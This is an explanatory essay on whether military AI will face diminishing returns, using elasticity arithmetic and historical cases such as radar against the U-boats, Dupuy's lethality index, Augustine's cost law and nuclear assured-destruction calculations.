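# Does artificial intelligence face the diminishing returns and doctrinal limits of earlier military technologies?

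## What is the disagreement about?

Military artificial intelligence is the use of computer systems to do work in war that otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, planning a supply route or steering a drone onto its target. Until recently, nearly all of it consisted of narrow programs that each did one job. Armed forces can now also use general-purpose AI, in which a single model can write software, translate, summarise intelligence reports and plan. Commercial companies keep improving these models.

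New weapons have usually brought large gains at first and smaller gains once opponents adjusted. Strategists disagree about whether general-purpose AI will follow the same pattern. Nearly all of them think AI is of some use to an army, but they differ over how much it will improve one and for how long.

One camp expects opponents to counter AI and copy it, as they have with earlier weapons, and expects armed forces to absorb it slowly. According to Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will change the problem. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, quote a scenario from the political scientist Michael Horowitz in which commercial AI spreads rapidly between militaries and early leads become hard to hold. Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, blames slow absorption on bureaucracy, sluggish procurement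 and military cultures that resist change, and Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, counts eight bottlenecks. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, goes furthest. He expects useful but "evolutionary" gains in intelligence analysis, logistics and administration, and he wants the Pentagon to wait until AI has proved reliable in combat conditions before redesigning its forces around it. His examples of unreliable AI are at least a year old, which is a long time in this field, but his historical argument that the Pentagon tends to reorganise too early does not depend on them.

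The other camp thinks AI shouldn't be compared with earlier weapons, because it improves the use, design and production of all of them. Clark and Patt, in *Treat AI As Intelligence — Not Technology*, urged officers to regard AI as a further form of intelligence that will run through all their equipment, as software already does. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, base much of their argument on AI's effect on science. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, sensing would then be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that boat's service life. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Gardels, in *The Warfare Of The Future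 Is Already Here*, that AI and drones amount to "the largest revolution in military affairs in history". Schmidt has founded drone-warfare companies and OpenAI sells AI, so both have a commercial interest in such claims.

The camps overlap more than this suggests. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI with electricity or the combustion engine rather than with any specific weapon, and the scenario of rapid copying also comes from him. Ding and Dafoe accept the comparison with electricity but draw a different lesson from it, that the largest military effects will arrive late and will favour countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Schmidt himself complains that American doctrine still revolves around expensive platforms built for another kind of war. Much of the debate is about whether AI is a weapon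 or an input to all weapons, but answering that question cannot settle the disagreement, because an input to all weapons can still bring diminishing returns.

### The vocabulary

*Doctrine* is the shared rules by which an armed force organises, trains and fights. Plummer recounts that in the 1950s the US Army expected tactical nuclear weapons to define the next war and replaced its regiments with dispersed "atomic-ready" battle groups, which turned out to be too small for prolonged combat.

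A *revolution in military affairs* is a combined change in technology, organisation and doctrine that makes older ways of fighting uncompetitive. The aircraft carrier is a standard case. *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, 2022) points out that the American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft, and attributes the American advantage to new ways of organising and using them. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who did most to spread the idea, held that technology only makes such a revolution possible.

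A *general-purpose technology* improves many activities and continues to improve over time. Electricity is the usual example, since within a few decades it powered searchlights, naval gunnery, telegraphs and factory machines. Ding and Dafoe add another defining feature, heavy dependence on *complements*, which are inputs that make another input more valuable, as a trained crew does for a tank. Factories gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but a great deal once they had rebuilt the plant so that each machine had its own motor. The scarcest complement is the *bottleneck*, which limits the rate of progress once everything else is plentiful.

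*Selection pressure* is the tendency of opponents to copy, counter or avoid whatever works, so that a weapon's early results overstate its later worth. A *countermeasure* is any device, tactic or deployment an army uses to reduce the effect of an opponent's weapon. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) reports that Russian jamming in Ukraine threatened the radio link to remotely piloted drones, and that the Ukrainians responded with drones that lock on to an image of the target before coming within the jammers' range, then steer themselves.

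### Three links between money and victory

A government that spends on military AI hopes for a political result. Three separate links connect the spending to that result, and returns can diminish at any of them.

The first link runs from resources (chips, electricity, data and engineers) to *AI capability*, which means how well an AI system performs cognitive tasks, as measured by tests or by work completed. Pruet and colleagues note that the largest models now take more than ten billion times as much computing as the largest models of 2010, and that performance improved steadily over that period. Whether steady improvement is a good return on such a large increase in computing is a question about this link alone.

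The next link is from capability to *military effectiveness*, meaning how well a force achieves its battlefield aims against a given opponent. Grossman and Goldman argue that a military needs a model that is good enough and that it can get into a working system, not the most advanced one. Their drone example supports this, because the image-locking technique has existed since the 1970s in costlier weapons, and the gain came from putting it on cheap drones. They also report that smaller, specialised models found some of the same software flaws as Mythos, a leading model from Anthropic. Capability can also be abundant while effectiveness barely improves. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, described that case to Pruet and colleagues as a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut.

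The last disagreement is about whether military effectiveness produces political results. US forces made over 13,000 strikes on Iran in a 39-day campaign that began in February 2026, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). In June the Iranian regime was still in place, it still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not achieved its objectives. One reason for such outcomes, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, is that destroying targets is different from controlling people and land, which takes soldiers. Weisiger (2025) likewise remarks in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the United States' problem in Afghanistan and Iraq was not a lack of military capacity.

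People on both sides treat evidence about one link as evidence about another. A record score on a reasoning test is evidence about capability, but it doesn't show whether a drone will get past a jammer. Slow procurement at the Pentagon is not evidence that the models have stopped improving. A disappointing end to a war is weak evidence about how well the winning side's software found its targets, since the problem may lie entirely in what happened after the targets were hit.

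### A worked example

Economists describe links of this kind with an *elasticity*, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by one per cent. If the elasticity is constant, multiplying the input by *k* multiplies the output by *k* raised to the power of the elasticity. When the elasticity is 1, the output rises in proportion to the input. When it is below 1, there are *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of input adds less output than the one before.

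If the elasticity is 0.5 both from capability to effectiveness and from effectiveness to political result, a tenfold rise in capability multiplies effectiveness by about 3.2 (the square root of 10) and the political result by about 1.8 (the square root of 3.2).

| AI capability | Military effectiveness | Political result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 5.6 |
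| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

Elasticities along a chain multiply, so the whole path from capability to result has an elasticity of 0.25, and a tenfold improvement in the result requires a ten-thousandfold improvement in capability. If AI made every other military input more valuable and so raised the elasticity between capability and effectiveness to 2, the elasticity of the whole path would be 1. The path as a whole would then no longer have diminishing returns, even though the political link was as weak as before. If the political link had an elasticity of zero, no improvement earlier in the chain would affect the result.

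The figure of 0.5 is invented, because research is not yet advanced enough to provide a real one. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a study for the research organisation RAND, offers a framework and a preliminary assessment. A smooth curve also represents politics poorly, since a government either falls or survives. The arithmetic is useful mainly for showing how moderate losses at two links combine into a large one.

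Diminishing returns also differ from a *ceiling*, a level of output that more of one input cannot raise while the other inputs stay fixed. The columns in the table have no ceiling, since they rise more and more slowly but never stop. By contrast, an artillery battery that receives 100 shells a day does have one. Better targeting might raise its hits from 30 to 60 and then to 90, but no targeting system can raise them above 100, because the battery has no more shells to fire. An army facing diminishing returns can still buy more of the same input and accept the rising price of each gain, but an army at a ceiling has to buy something else.

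Selection pressure differs from both diminishing returns and doctrinal limits. Diminishing returns would mean that an army's tenth drone squadron adds less than its first, on the same day and against the same enemy. Under selection pressure, the enemy adapts, for example by bringing in an effective jammer, and all ten squadrons lose value together.

The table's figures are also *absolute* gains, which compare a force with its own past and leave out any improvement by the opponent. In war the *relative* gain usually matters more. If both sides raise their capability tenfold, both become 3.2 times as effective as before and neither is ahead. If one side manages tenfold and the other fivefold, the leader has twice the capability of its rival, about 1.4 times the effectiveness and about 1.2 times the result. Two armies could therefore improve their technology enormously and remain roughly where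 they began relative to each other, though the fighting between them might be far more destructive. Both would also have moved far ahead of any third country that had not improved.

### Why the answer matters

First, the size and durability of the gains affect how hard states race. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, predicted that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and called the transformation a race. Racing makes sense if a lead is valuable and lasts. If the advantage of going first is small, as Weisiger argues, states have less reason to hurry or cut corners.

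They also affect how much a state fears a rival's lead. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one of them permanently behind in AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the trailing country loses more by attacking its rival's AI programme than by living with it. If the benefits arrive abruptly and bring what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, an early attack becomes more tempting. Mistaken beliefs can also do harm. According to Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, wars often begin when an aggressor has a theory of how to win quickly and fairly easily, and such theories often rest on some new technology.

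People also disagree about what to buy. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that in October 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted $50 billion to scale up autonomous and robotic systems. Whether money is better spent on such machines or on the software inside them depends on which is the bottleneck. Schmidt has faith in AI, but he points to the factories. By his figures, Russia is aiming to build 1,000 Shahed attack drones a day, while Lockheed Martin produced 600 Patriot interceptors in all of last year.

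## Why have the gains from new weapons usually shrunk?

The gains from a new weapon shrink as enemies adapt by building countermeasures, spreading out their troops or acquiring the weapon themselves. Rising costs also shrink the gains, and could do so even if no enemy reacted.

### Countermeasures

Edward Luttwak, an American strategist, built his book *Strategy* (1987) on the observation that the enemy in war thinks and reacts. An army that improves its tanks gives its enemy a reason to work on antitank weapons, and the better the tanks perform, the stronger the reason. An enemy that loses a few ships to a new weapon may tolerate it, but one that loses dozens will take scientists off other projects, take apart captured examples and accept awkward changes to its own equipment. Success therefore shortens a weapon's useful life, and a mediocre device can last longer because nobody bothers to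 defeat it. According to Defense.info's *The Logic of War and Peace* (2020), a review of the book, Luttwak held that new technology gives an advantage only briefly before counters arrive, followed by counters to those counters.

In a talk about his book *Strategy*, Luttwak (2002) took the idea to its limit. If no countermeasure could defeat an antitank weapon, armies would stop using tanks and the weapon would have no targets. It would seem worthless if judged by the number of tanks it destroyed, even though depriving an enemy of tanks is a large gain. Counting the losses a weapon inflicts can therefore understate its effect, and the casualty figures below share that flaw.

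Luttwak allowed for exceptions when he wrote, in a passage quoted in Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy*, that a course of action will tend to evolve into its opposite "unless" something outweighs the logic of strategy. The foreword to a critique from the Strategic Studies Institute, a US Army research centre, raises the question of where policy fits into this logic. For anyone judging a new technology, the more serious gap is that the logic gives no way to predict whether a counter will take a month or ten years, or how much of the weapon's effect it will remove.

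Governments also sometimes neglect countermeasures they could develop. The historian Theodore Ropp gave two examples in the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army directed by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. Late in the First World War, Germany failed to develop antitank weapons and tactics because they would supposedly harm German morale. Ropp suspected that Japan gave antisubmarine vessels a low priority in the Second World War partly out of a similar fear, since building them would have been a public admission of weakness.

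### Radar and the U-boats, 1941 to 1945

Historians can date nearly every move in the contest between Allied radar and German radar detectors in the Battle of the Atlantic, which is true of few such contests. Submarines of the period could stay underwater only for a limited time. They travelled on the surface, preferably at night, and had to come up to recharge their batteries, so an aircraft that could find them in the dark threatened them wherever it could fly.

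| Date | Move | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1941 | Allied aircraft begin to carry metre-wave radar | |
| June 1942 | British aircraft add a powerful searchlight | |
| Summer 1942 | Germany introduces the Metox receiver | About 18 months after the radar |
| February–March 1943 | The Allies introduce 10-centimetre radar | 6 to 9 months after Metox |
| September 1943 | Germany introduces the Naxos receiver | About 6 months after the new radar |
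| February 1944 | A better aerial makes Naxos effective | About a year after the new radar |

Most of these dates come from OP-20-G's *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history that the US Navy's codebreakers compiled largely from German radio messages. They reported that the first airborne radar soon led to more sinkings. But British radar scientists, in a note reproduced by the Signals Museum, recalled that U-boats operated largely unhindered in the Bay of Biscay until the summer of 1942, because aircrews could rarely see a submarine at night even after the radar had found it. By their account, aircrews needed a searchlight as well as radar.

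The Germans captured a radar set in the spring of 1942 and responded with Metox, a radar receiver for submarines. The receiver picked up the original pulse, which is far stronger than the echo that returns to the aircraft, so the submarine could detect the aircraft first and dive. A Paris firm put Metox together in a hurry. It had a range of about six miles, broke down often and could not show the crew which direction the aircraft was coming from. Despite these faults it worked. U-boat messages from November and December 1942 were full of radar warnings, and Allied shipping losses stayed high.

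Metox could not detect wavelengths below 60 centimetres, so it could not pick up the 10-centimetre radar that arrived early in 1943. British physicists had built the cavity magnetron, which made such short waves practical, in 1940, well before Metox existed. Almost at once, the Germans had enough evidence to recognise the problem. In February their naval ordnance office reported that a radar set from a captured British aircraft worked on a wavelength too short for any German receiver. On 7 March, the day before an American aircraft sank his boat, the commander of U-156 radioed that there was a new kind of radar and that Metox was useless.

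The U-boat command nevertheless spent the next six months pursuing wrong explanations. It added a visual indicator to Metox, thinking that operators simply could not hear the new pulses. The indicator detected some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean, which seemed to confirm the theory for a couple of months. The Germans then suspected infra-red detectors and coated submarines in special paint. In August they decided that Allied aircraft were homing on emissions from Metox itself, and ordered captains to lock away an essential part of it. The Naxos receiver covered the right wavelengths in September, but it had a very short warning range and the crew had to take down its fragile aerial before every dive.

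Meanwhile the balance of losses had turned against the U-boats. According to the Royal Navy (2021), 30 U-boats fought the 16 escorts of convoy ONS5 in late April and early May 1943. They sank 13 merchant ships but lost six submarines. Two weeks later, the escorts of another convoy sank three attackers, and the convoy lost no merchant ships. Germany lost 34 U-boats in May. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the German navy, called it "a frightful total" and ordered his boats out of the Atlantic.

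The Commonwealth War Graves Commission (CWGC, 2023) also credits the long-range Liberator bombers that closed the gap in mid-ocean air cover, and there is no way to tell how many of the 34 boats were lost because of radar and how many because of the bombers. Codebreaking helped too, because the Allies could read German messages and see whether each countermeasure worked, while the Germans had to guess why their boats were disappearing.

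The cycle ended with the Allies well ahead. Germany fielded an adequate detector about nine months after Dönitz's retreat, but it did not restore the freedom the U-boats had in 1942. The snorkel, a breathing mast introduced in 1944, let submarines run their engines under water and made them harder to find. But as late as April 1945, Berlin told a base in the Far East that it still had no equipment that could detect centimetre radar while a boat was using its snorkel. Luttwak was right that a counter would come, but Germany lost the campaign because it came a year late.

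### Changed deployment

Armies can often make a weapon less effective without inventing anything, by giving it fewer targets. Trevor Dupuy tried to measure this effect in a 1964 study. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (2017) describes the study as 58 case studies by 21 authors, from which Dupuy drew a single index of how deadly each weapon could be in theory.

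The index multiplies six numbers:

- how many times the weapon can strike in an hour
- how many men each strike could hit
- the chance that a hit puts a man out of action
- a factor for range
- accuracy
- reliability

The range factor is 1 plus the square root of one-thousandth of the range in yards, so a range of 600 yards gives about 1.77. A mid-nineteenth-century rifle could fire 150 shots an hour, each able to hit one man, and has values of 0.8 for effect, 0.8 for accuracy and 0.9 for reliability. Multiplying these numbers by the range factor gives a score of about 154. A sword scores 20, a First World War machine gun 12,730 and a French 75-millimetre field gun 340,000. For tanks and aircraft, Dupuy multiplied the firepower by the square root of the speed and added a bonus for the ability to withstand damage.

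He then added up the weapons of a typical force of 100,000 men in four wars and compared the total with the area the force occupied.

| War | Theoretical lethality (millions) | Area (square miles) | Area per soldier (square metres) | Lethality per square mile (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 | 8.05 | 210 | 0.7 |
| American Civil War | 14.3 | 10.3 | 270 | 1.4 |
| First World War | 232.8 | 140 | 3,600 | 1.7 |
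| Second World War | 1,280.5 | 1,727 | 45,000 | 0.7 |

Between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, the theoretical lethality of weapons rose about 230-fold and the area per soldier about 215-fold, so lethality per square mile hardly changed. It was roughly twice as high in the two intervening wars, when Dupuy thought tactics had fallen behind weapons.

Scores for individual weapons also rose far more than the casualties they caused. By the index, the 105-millimetre howitzer of the Second World War was about 160 times as lethal as a Napoleonic 12-pounder cannon. But the study estimated that each howitzer caused slightly fewer casualties in a day of battle, 20.1 compared with 23.6 for the cannon. A Second World War machine gun scored about 380 times as high as a flintlock musket and caused about 3.4 times as many casualties. These estimates are uncertain, and Dupuy admitted that the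 figures for different wars might not be comparable. In one place the study rates Napoleonic cannon as 3.4 times as deadly as Civil War cannon, and in another as about seven times as deadly.

As weapons became more lethal, armies tended to lose a smaller share of their men, though the trend was less steady. In the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) the winner of a battle typically lost 15 per cent of his men killed and wounded and the loser 30 per cent. By the wars of the French Revolution the figures had fallen to 9 and 16 per cent, but Napoleon's dense columns pushed them back up to 15 and 20. Most of those battles lasted about a day. Dupuy put the losses of a Second World War division in action at 1 to 3 per cent a day. In a passage quoted by The Dupuy Institute, he wrote that loss rates in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 were similar to those of intensive Second World War battles, and that the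 rates in both wars were lower than in the First World War.

The 1964 study also gives peak daily loss rates for the most heavily engaged units over one to three days: 20.5 per cent for American troops in the Meuse-Argonne offensive of 1918 and 18 per cent in Normandy in 1944. These figures seem to show no decline, but *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986) warns against comparing rates without accounting for the size of the unit and the length of the fighting, because small units always suffer higher rates than large ones.

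### What is weak in the index

Several inputs to Dupuy's scores are guesses. He assumed that one sword stroke in five disables a man and that a 12-pound cannonball mows down a file of 12, and he conceded that he had set the range constant "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively". By 1986 he had cut the score for the First World War machine gun from 12,730 to 3,463 and for the Second World War medium tank from 2.2 million to 935,000, and had more than doubled the score for a heavy American gun. Changes of this size hardly matter to a trend that runs from 20 for a sword to several hundred million for a nuclear weapon, but they do matter to the close match in the table, especially as Dupuy had also cut his Second World War area figure by almost 40 per cent by 1980.

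More fundamentally, the index assumes that targets are packed together. Dupuy allowed each target four square feet, so a 75-millimetre shell that bursts over 2,700 square feet is counted as hitting 675 men. If a First World War corps had spread itself evenly over its area, about one such shell in 14 would have burst over a man. The true figure was higher because soldiers bunched up near the front and gunners aimed, but the index still measures lethality against an enemy who has not adapted. It is therefore a fair guide to how much lethality is lost when the enemy adapts, but it poorly predicts what a weapon will do.

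The link between dispersion and losses is also less certain than Dupuy believed. Lawrence (1996), in *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat*, tested it on a database of 605 engagements. He measured dispersion as men per kilometre of front, because nobody can reliably measure a formation's depth. Daily losses were roughly flat from 1600 to about 1815 and fell only afterwards. He could not find a mathematical relationship between dispersion and casualties, and neither could the other researchers he consulted.

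In one of his comparisons, armies in the American Civil War lost men more slowly than Napoleon's had, although they stood about as densely along the front and faced better rifles. The 1964 study attributes this to the rifle's longer range, which made opposing armies fight further apart. The added distance weakened the artillery and cancelled much of the rifle's own advantage. Lawrence proposed replacing "dispersion" with a broader idea, the effort to reduce casualties, which also includes fighting at longer range and using cover and concealment.

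Troops don't need orders to make that effort. Dupuy thought that seventeenth-century soldiers had begun to spread out without permission because they were afraid, according to a paper quoted in Woodford (2017), in *Human Factors In Warfare*. Ropp likewise suggested that small units learn to counter a deadlier weapon faster than they learn to exploit one. In the First World War, troops learned early how to defend with machine guns and how to survive them, but hardly anyone used them well in an assault until the last stages of the war. If this pattern is general, the gains from a new weapon begin to shrink before its owner has fully learned to use it.

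### The modern system

The political scientist Stephen Biddle turned these habits into a theory of why armies win. In the first chapter of *Military Power* (2004), he argued that by 1914 firepower had become so lethal that moving in mass across open ground was suicidal, and that later technology has only extended the distance at which exposed troops can be killed. He called armies' main answer to this firepower since 1918 the *modern system*. In small units, it consists of cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressing the enemy's fire, independent movement, and *combined arms*, in which infantry, tanks and artillery protect one another's weak points. Across a whole campaign, it adds depth, reserves and the concentration of force on a chosen sector.

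A defender with all his troops in one line loses everything when the line breaks. Defending in depth means placing them in successive positions over many miles, with reserves behind. The attacker then has to fight repeatedly, outruns his own artillery and supplies, and meets fresh troops when his own are tired. Better guns help him much more against the first position than against the last.

*Military Power* draws on historical cases, statistics and computer simulation. According to a review in the Washington Examiner, Biddle chose cases that would seem to favour the rival view that material strength decides battles. In the spring of 1918, German infantry broke through the British lines with much the same kinds of weapon used during the years of deadlock. In July 1944, three British armoured divisions with overwhelming air support failed to break through a deep German defence near Caen. The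 third case is the Gulf War of 1991, and Biddle used simulations to refight one of its tank battles with different tactics and equipment. He also looked for the same pattern in databases of battles and wars. He concluded that neither numbers nor technology explains victory unless one also knows how the armies used what they had.

Biddle's case studies are more persuasive than his statistics. No database records how well a battalion used terrain for cover, so the statistics have to rely on indirect signs of skill, and analysts can easily assume that the winner was skilled. Reviewers have differed on how much Biddle claims. A 2005 review of *Military Power* presented him as arguing that the way an army fights matters as much as its size and technology, which is less than he claimed. His theory covers major land warfare and applies poorly to the open sea or the sky, where there is little cover.

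### Copying

Countermeasures and dispersal reduce a weapon's effect on its target, while copying removes the owner's lead even though the weapon remains just as deadly. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, a battleship so much better armed than its predecessors that it made them obsolete. Germany began building its own the following year. Since most of the obsolete battleships were British, Britain had in some respects made it easier for Germany to catch up.

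Armies copy methods as well as machines. Ropp traces the accurate British rifle fire that astonished the Germans in 1914 to Britain's experience of facing Boer riflemen in South Africa. According to another essay in the 1964 study, the weapons of the major powers had been "remarkably similar" and had not differed significantly in effectiveness, which fits Daniels's point about the American and Japanese aircraft carriers.

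Scholars disagree about how quickly rivals can copy new weapons. A latecomer saves money because it knows the weapon can work and can skip the designs that failed. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argued that this advantage has faded because modern weapons have become more complex. Germany could match a dreadnought within a few years, but building a stealth fighter takes accumulated experience that a stolen blueprint does not provide. If they are right, the rising cost of weapons gives some protection against copying.

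### Rising cost

Norman Augustine, a Pentagon official who later ran a large aerospace company, plotted the price of American tactical aircraft from the Wright brothers' Model A of 1910 to the F/A-18 of the early 1980s. According to *Augustine's Law* (Johnstone 2024), the average price quadrupled every decade. Augustine extended the line and found that a single aircraft would cost the whole US defence budget by 2054 and more than the national product by around 2150. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* gives the trend as a tenfold increase every twenty years, or a little over threefold a decade.

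The quadrupling includes inflation. American consumer prices rose about eightfold between 1913 and 1980, and after adjusting for that, the increase is nearly threefold a decade. Augustine also found that cost tracked the passage of time better than changes in speed or manoeuvrability.

British analysts reached similar conclusions. *Towards Starship Enterprise* (1983), a paper by David Kirkpatrick and Philip Pugh listed in *Augustine, Costs and Defense Industries*, asked whether the trends in unit costs were inexorable. If they were, Britain would end up with a navy of one ship, an army of one tank and an air force of one starship. Defence economists commonly explain these trends by comparing weapons to entries in a tournament. A fighter that is slightly worse than its opponent may be nearly useless, so each side will spend a great deal on a small edge, which disappears when the other side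 does the same.

Mary Kaldor, a British scholar of war, put more of the blame on institutions. In *The Baroque Arsenal* (1981) she argued that the tank, the combat aircraft and the warship were mature by the end of the Second World War, and that armed services and manufacturers kept elaborating them because their organisations depended on them. Each generation was more complicated, harder to maintain and much more expensive, but added less military benefit.

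The evidence for rising costs is better than the evidence for shrinking benefits. Augustine's data contain prices but no measure of combat value, so they can't show whether returns diminished. If combat value doubled in a decade when prices quadrupled, the elasticity would be 0.5, as in the worked example above, and Kaldor would have a strong case. If combat value also quadrupled, there would be no diminishing returns. *Rethinking Augustine's Law* (2021) notes that nobody seemed to have examined the mechanics of the law in detail, four decades after Augustine proposed it.

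Augustine's projection of aircraft prices has failed. It implied that a fighter costing $20 million in 1982 would have a $5 billion successor by 2022, but an F-35 costs about $100 million. SAE International's *Digitally Transforming the Future of Defense* (2025) also concludes that the world is not on course for the $800 billion aircraft he projected, though it still argues for drones as a cheaper way to bring new technology into service. Governments facing high prices cancel programmes, buy fewer aircraft and keep old ones flying, so part of the burden takes the form of smaller fleets.

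Drones in Ukraine have revived interest in cheap, specialised weapons as a way out of this spiral, but Luttwak doubted that such escapes last. *The Paradoxes of War*, Reason's review of his book, lists the search for cheap weapons that can defeat expensive general-purpose forces among the efforts subject to his paradox. An enemy needs only one countermeasure against a weapon that threatens in only one way, whereas a versatile force can change how it attacks.

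### When the opponent cannot adapt

The opponents described so far were able to respond. A force that lacks the new technology, or the skill to survive it, can lose catastrophically. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army under British command used machine guns, artillery and magazine rifles against massed charges. It killed about 10,000 men and lost about 50. European armies already had the same weapons, so much of the advantage had cancelled out among them.

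Biddle's theory predicts such results. It holds that the modern system "damps the effect of technological change", but only for armies that have mastered it. As weapons improve, standing in the open becomes more dangerous, so the gap widens between armies that can avoid exposure and those that cannot. Averages over all battles don't show this gap. A new sensor might make almost no difference between two skilled armies but be devastating against an unskilled one.

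According to the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, a weapon does the greatest and most lasting damage to morale when troops have no chance of defending themselves against it, and even a rudimentary defence helps to sustain them. Still, better technology does not guarantee victory. Lawrence removed three seventeenth-century battles from one of his charts because small Scottish forces, armed mostly with swords, had beaten a "modern" army so thoroughly that they distorted the averages.

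Shrinking gains are a poor reason to stop buying new weapons. Evenly matched sides may gain little from the next improvement, but a side that goes without it can stop being a match for its opponent, as the U-boats did in 1943. Replacing equipment is often easier than changing how forces fight. Germany, for example, produced the Metox radar detector within months of capturing a radar. Dispersed fighting requires junior officers who can act without orders, and some autocratic governments would rather accept heavier losses than trust their officers that far.

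## Have any technologies escaped the pattern?

Nuclear weapons are the strongest counterexample to the pattern of diminishing returns, because no country has built a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack. Electricity is a different kind of exception, in that its military value kept growing for decades and no enemy could counter it as a whole. Ding and Dafoe observe that security scholars tend to compare AI with nuclear weapons.

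### Why no defence restored the old balance

Before 1945, air defences could defeat a bombing campaign without stopping most of the bombers on any one raid. If defenders shoot down one aircraft in ten on every raid, a force without replacements loses about two-thirds of its strength in ten raids. A nuclear attacker needs only one raid, because a defence that stops 40 of 400 warheads still lets 360 through, and each can wreck a city.

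By 1966 the Soviet Union appeared to be building missile defences around Moscow. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara considered how the United States would respond to a far larger system, which he thought would cost the Soviet Union the equivalent of $25 billion over five years. He would put the new Poseidon missile on existing submarines and fit land-based missiles with penetration aids, which help warheads get past interceptors. By his figures, both measures together would cost about $3.4 billion over five years, roughly a seventh as much as the defence.

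He was just as doubtful about defending American cities. He thought a programme to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible attack, however the Soviet Union responded, was "probably infeasible". According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a commentary in the State Department's published records, Pentagon studies found that deaths in a nuclear war would be very high whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or 52.

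Countermeasures to nuclear weapons existed, but the attacker could offset them for much less than they cost. The cost ratio depends on the technology of the day and the size of the attack. McNamara thought a light defence could give fairly complete protection against the few missiles China might have in the 1970s.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Between those dates only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it did not have many. In mid-1948 it had about 50 bombs. Only slow, propeller-driven aircraft could carry them, and jet fighters were coming into service. Yet that year's war plan, Fleetwood, called for 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that has studied nuclear war planning.

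The monopoly did give Western governments some protection after they demobilised their armies. Oelrich (2001) recounts in *Sizing Post-Cold War Nuclear Forces* that the Soviet Union had not demobilised to the same extent, and that the United States explicitly planned to make up the difference with nuclear weapons. It is impossible to know whether the bomb kept Soviet troops out of Western Europe. As Oelrich points out, if neither side ever seriously considered war, the bomb did not dissuade anyone from starting one.

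The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments across Eastern Europe, blockading West Berlin for almost a year, or building its own bomb sooner than the West had expected. Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking before the Soviets had a bomb. The US government chose not to, and a few dozen bombs probably could not have disarmed the Soviet Union or stopped its army from marching west.

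Copying then removed the American lead, much as it had removed Britain's lead in dreadnoughts. In 1958 a secret government committee estimated the effects of a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1961. According to the National Security Archive, 553 weapons exploded on the United States in the committee's scenario and killed 50 million of the country's 179 million people. In 13 years the United States had gone from a nuclear monopoly to expecting such losses from an attack, even though it had kept building weapons throughout.

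This history suggests that the great change in nuclear weapons came during the 1950s rather than with the first bombs. Arsenals grew into the hundreds and then the thousands, and hydrogen bombs raised the yield of a single weapon from about 20 kilotons to a megaton or more. The first few dozen bombs were a more efficient way of doing what bomber fleets had already done to Tokyo, and American officers at first saw them that way.

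### The flat part of the curve

By the early 1960s, officials in Washington were asking how many weapons were enough. McNamara's answer was *assured destruction*, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a surprise attack. In a 1962 memorandum to President Kennedy, he suggested that killing 25 per cent of the population and destroying more than two-thirds of industry would be enough.

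Two of his former officials, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, set out the calculation in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). According to the Office of the Historian, they estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 59 per cent of Soviet industry. With 200 warheads, the figures would rise to 21 and 72 per cent. Beyond that, they wrote, the returns diminished sharply relative to the expense.

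McNamara had earlier done the same calculation with slightly different figures, which the Natural Resources Defense Council reprinted. The last column below is calculated from his figures.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed | Industry destroyed per extra 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% | 50 points |
| 200 | 19% | 65% | 15 points |
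| 400 | 28% | 74% | 4.5 points |
| 800 | 39% | 77% | 0.75 points |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% | 0.5 points |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% | 0.25 points |

The curve flattens because the first warheads go to the largest cities. McNamara explained that after about 850 warheads, each additional one would fall on a town of fewer than 20,000 people.

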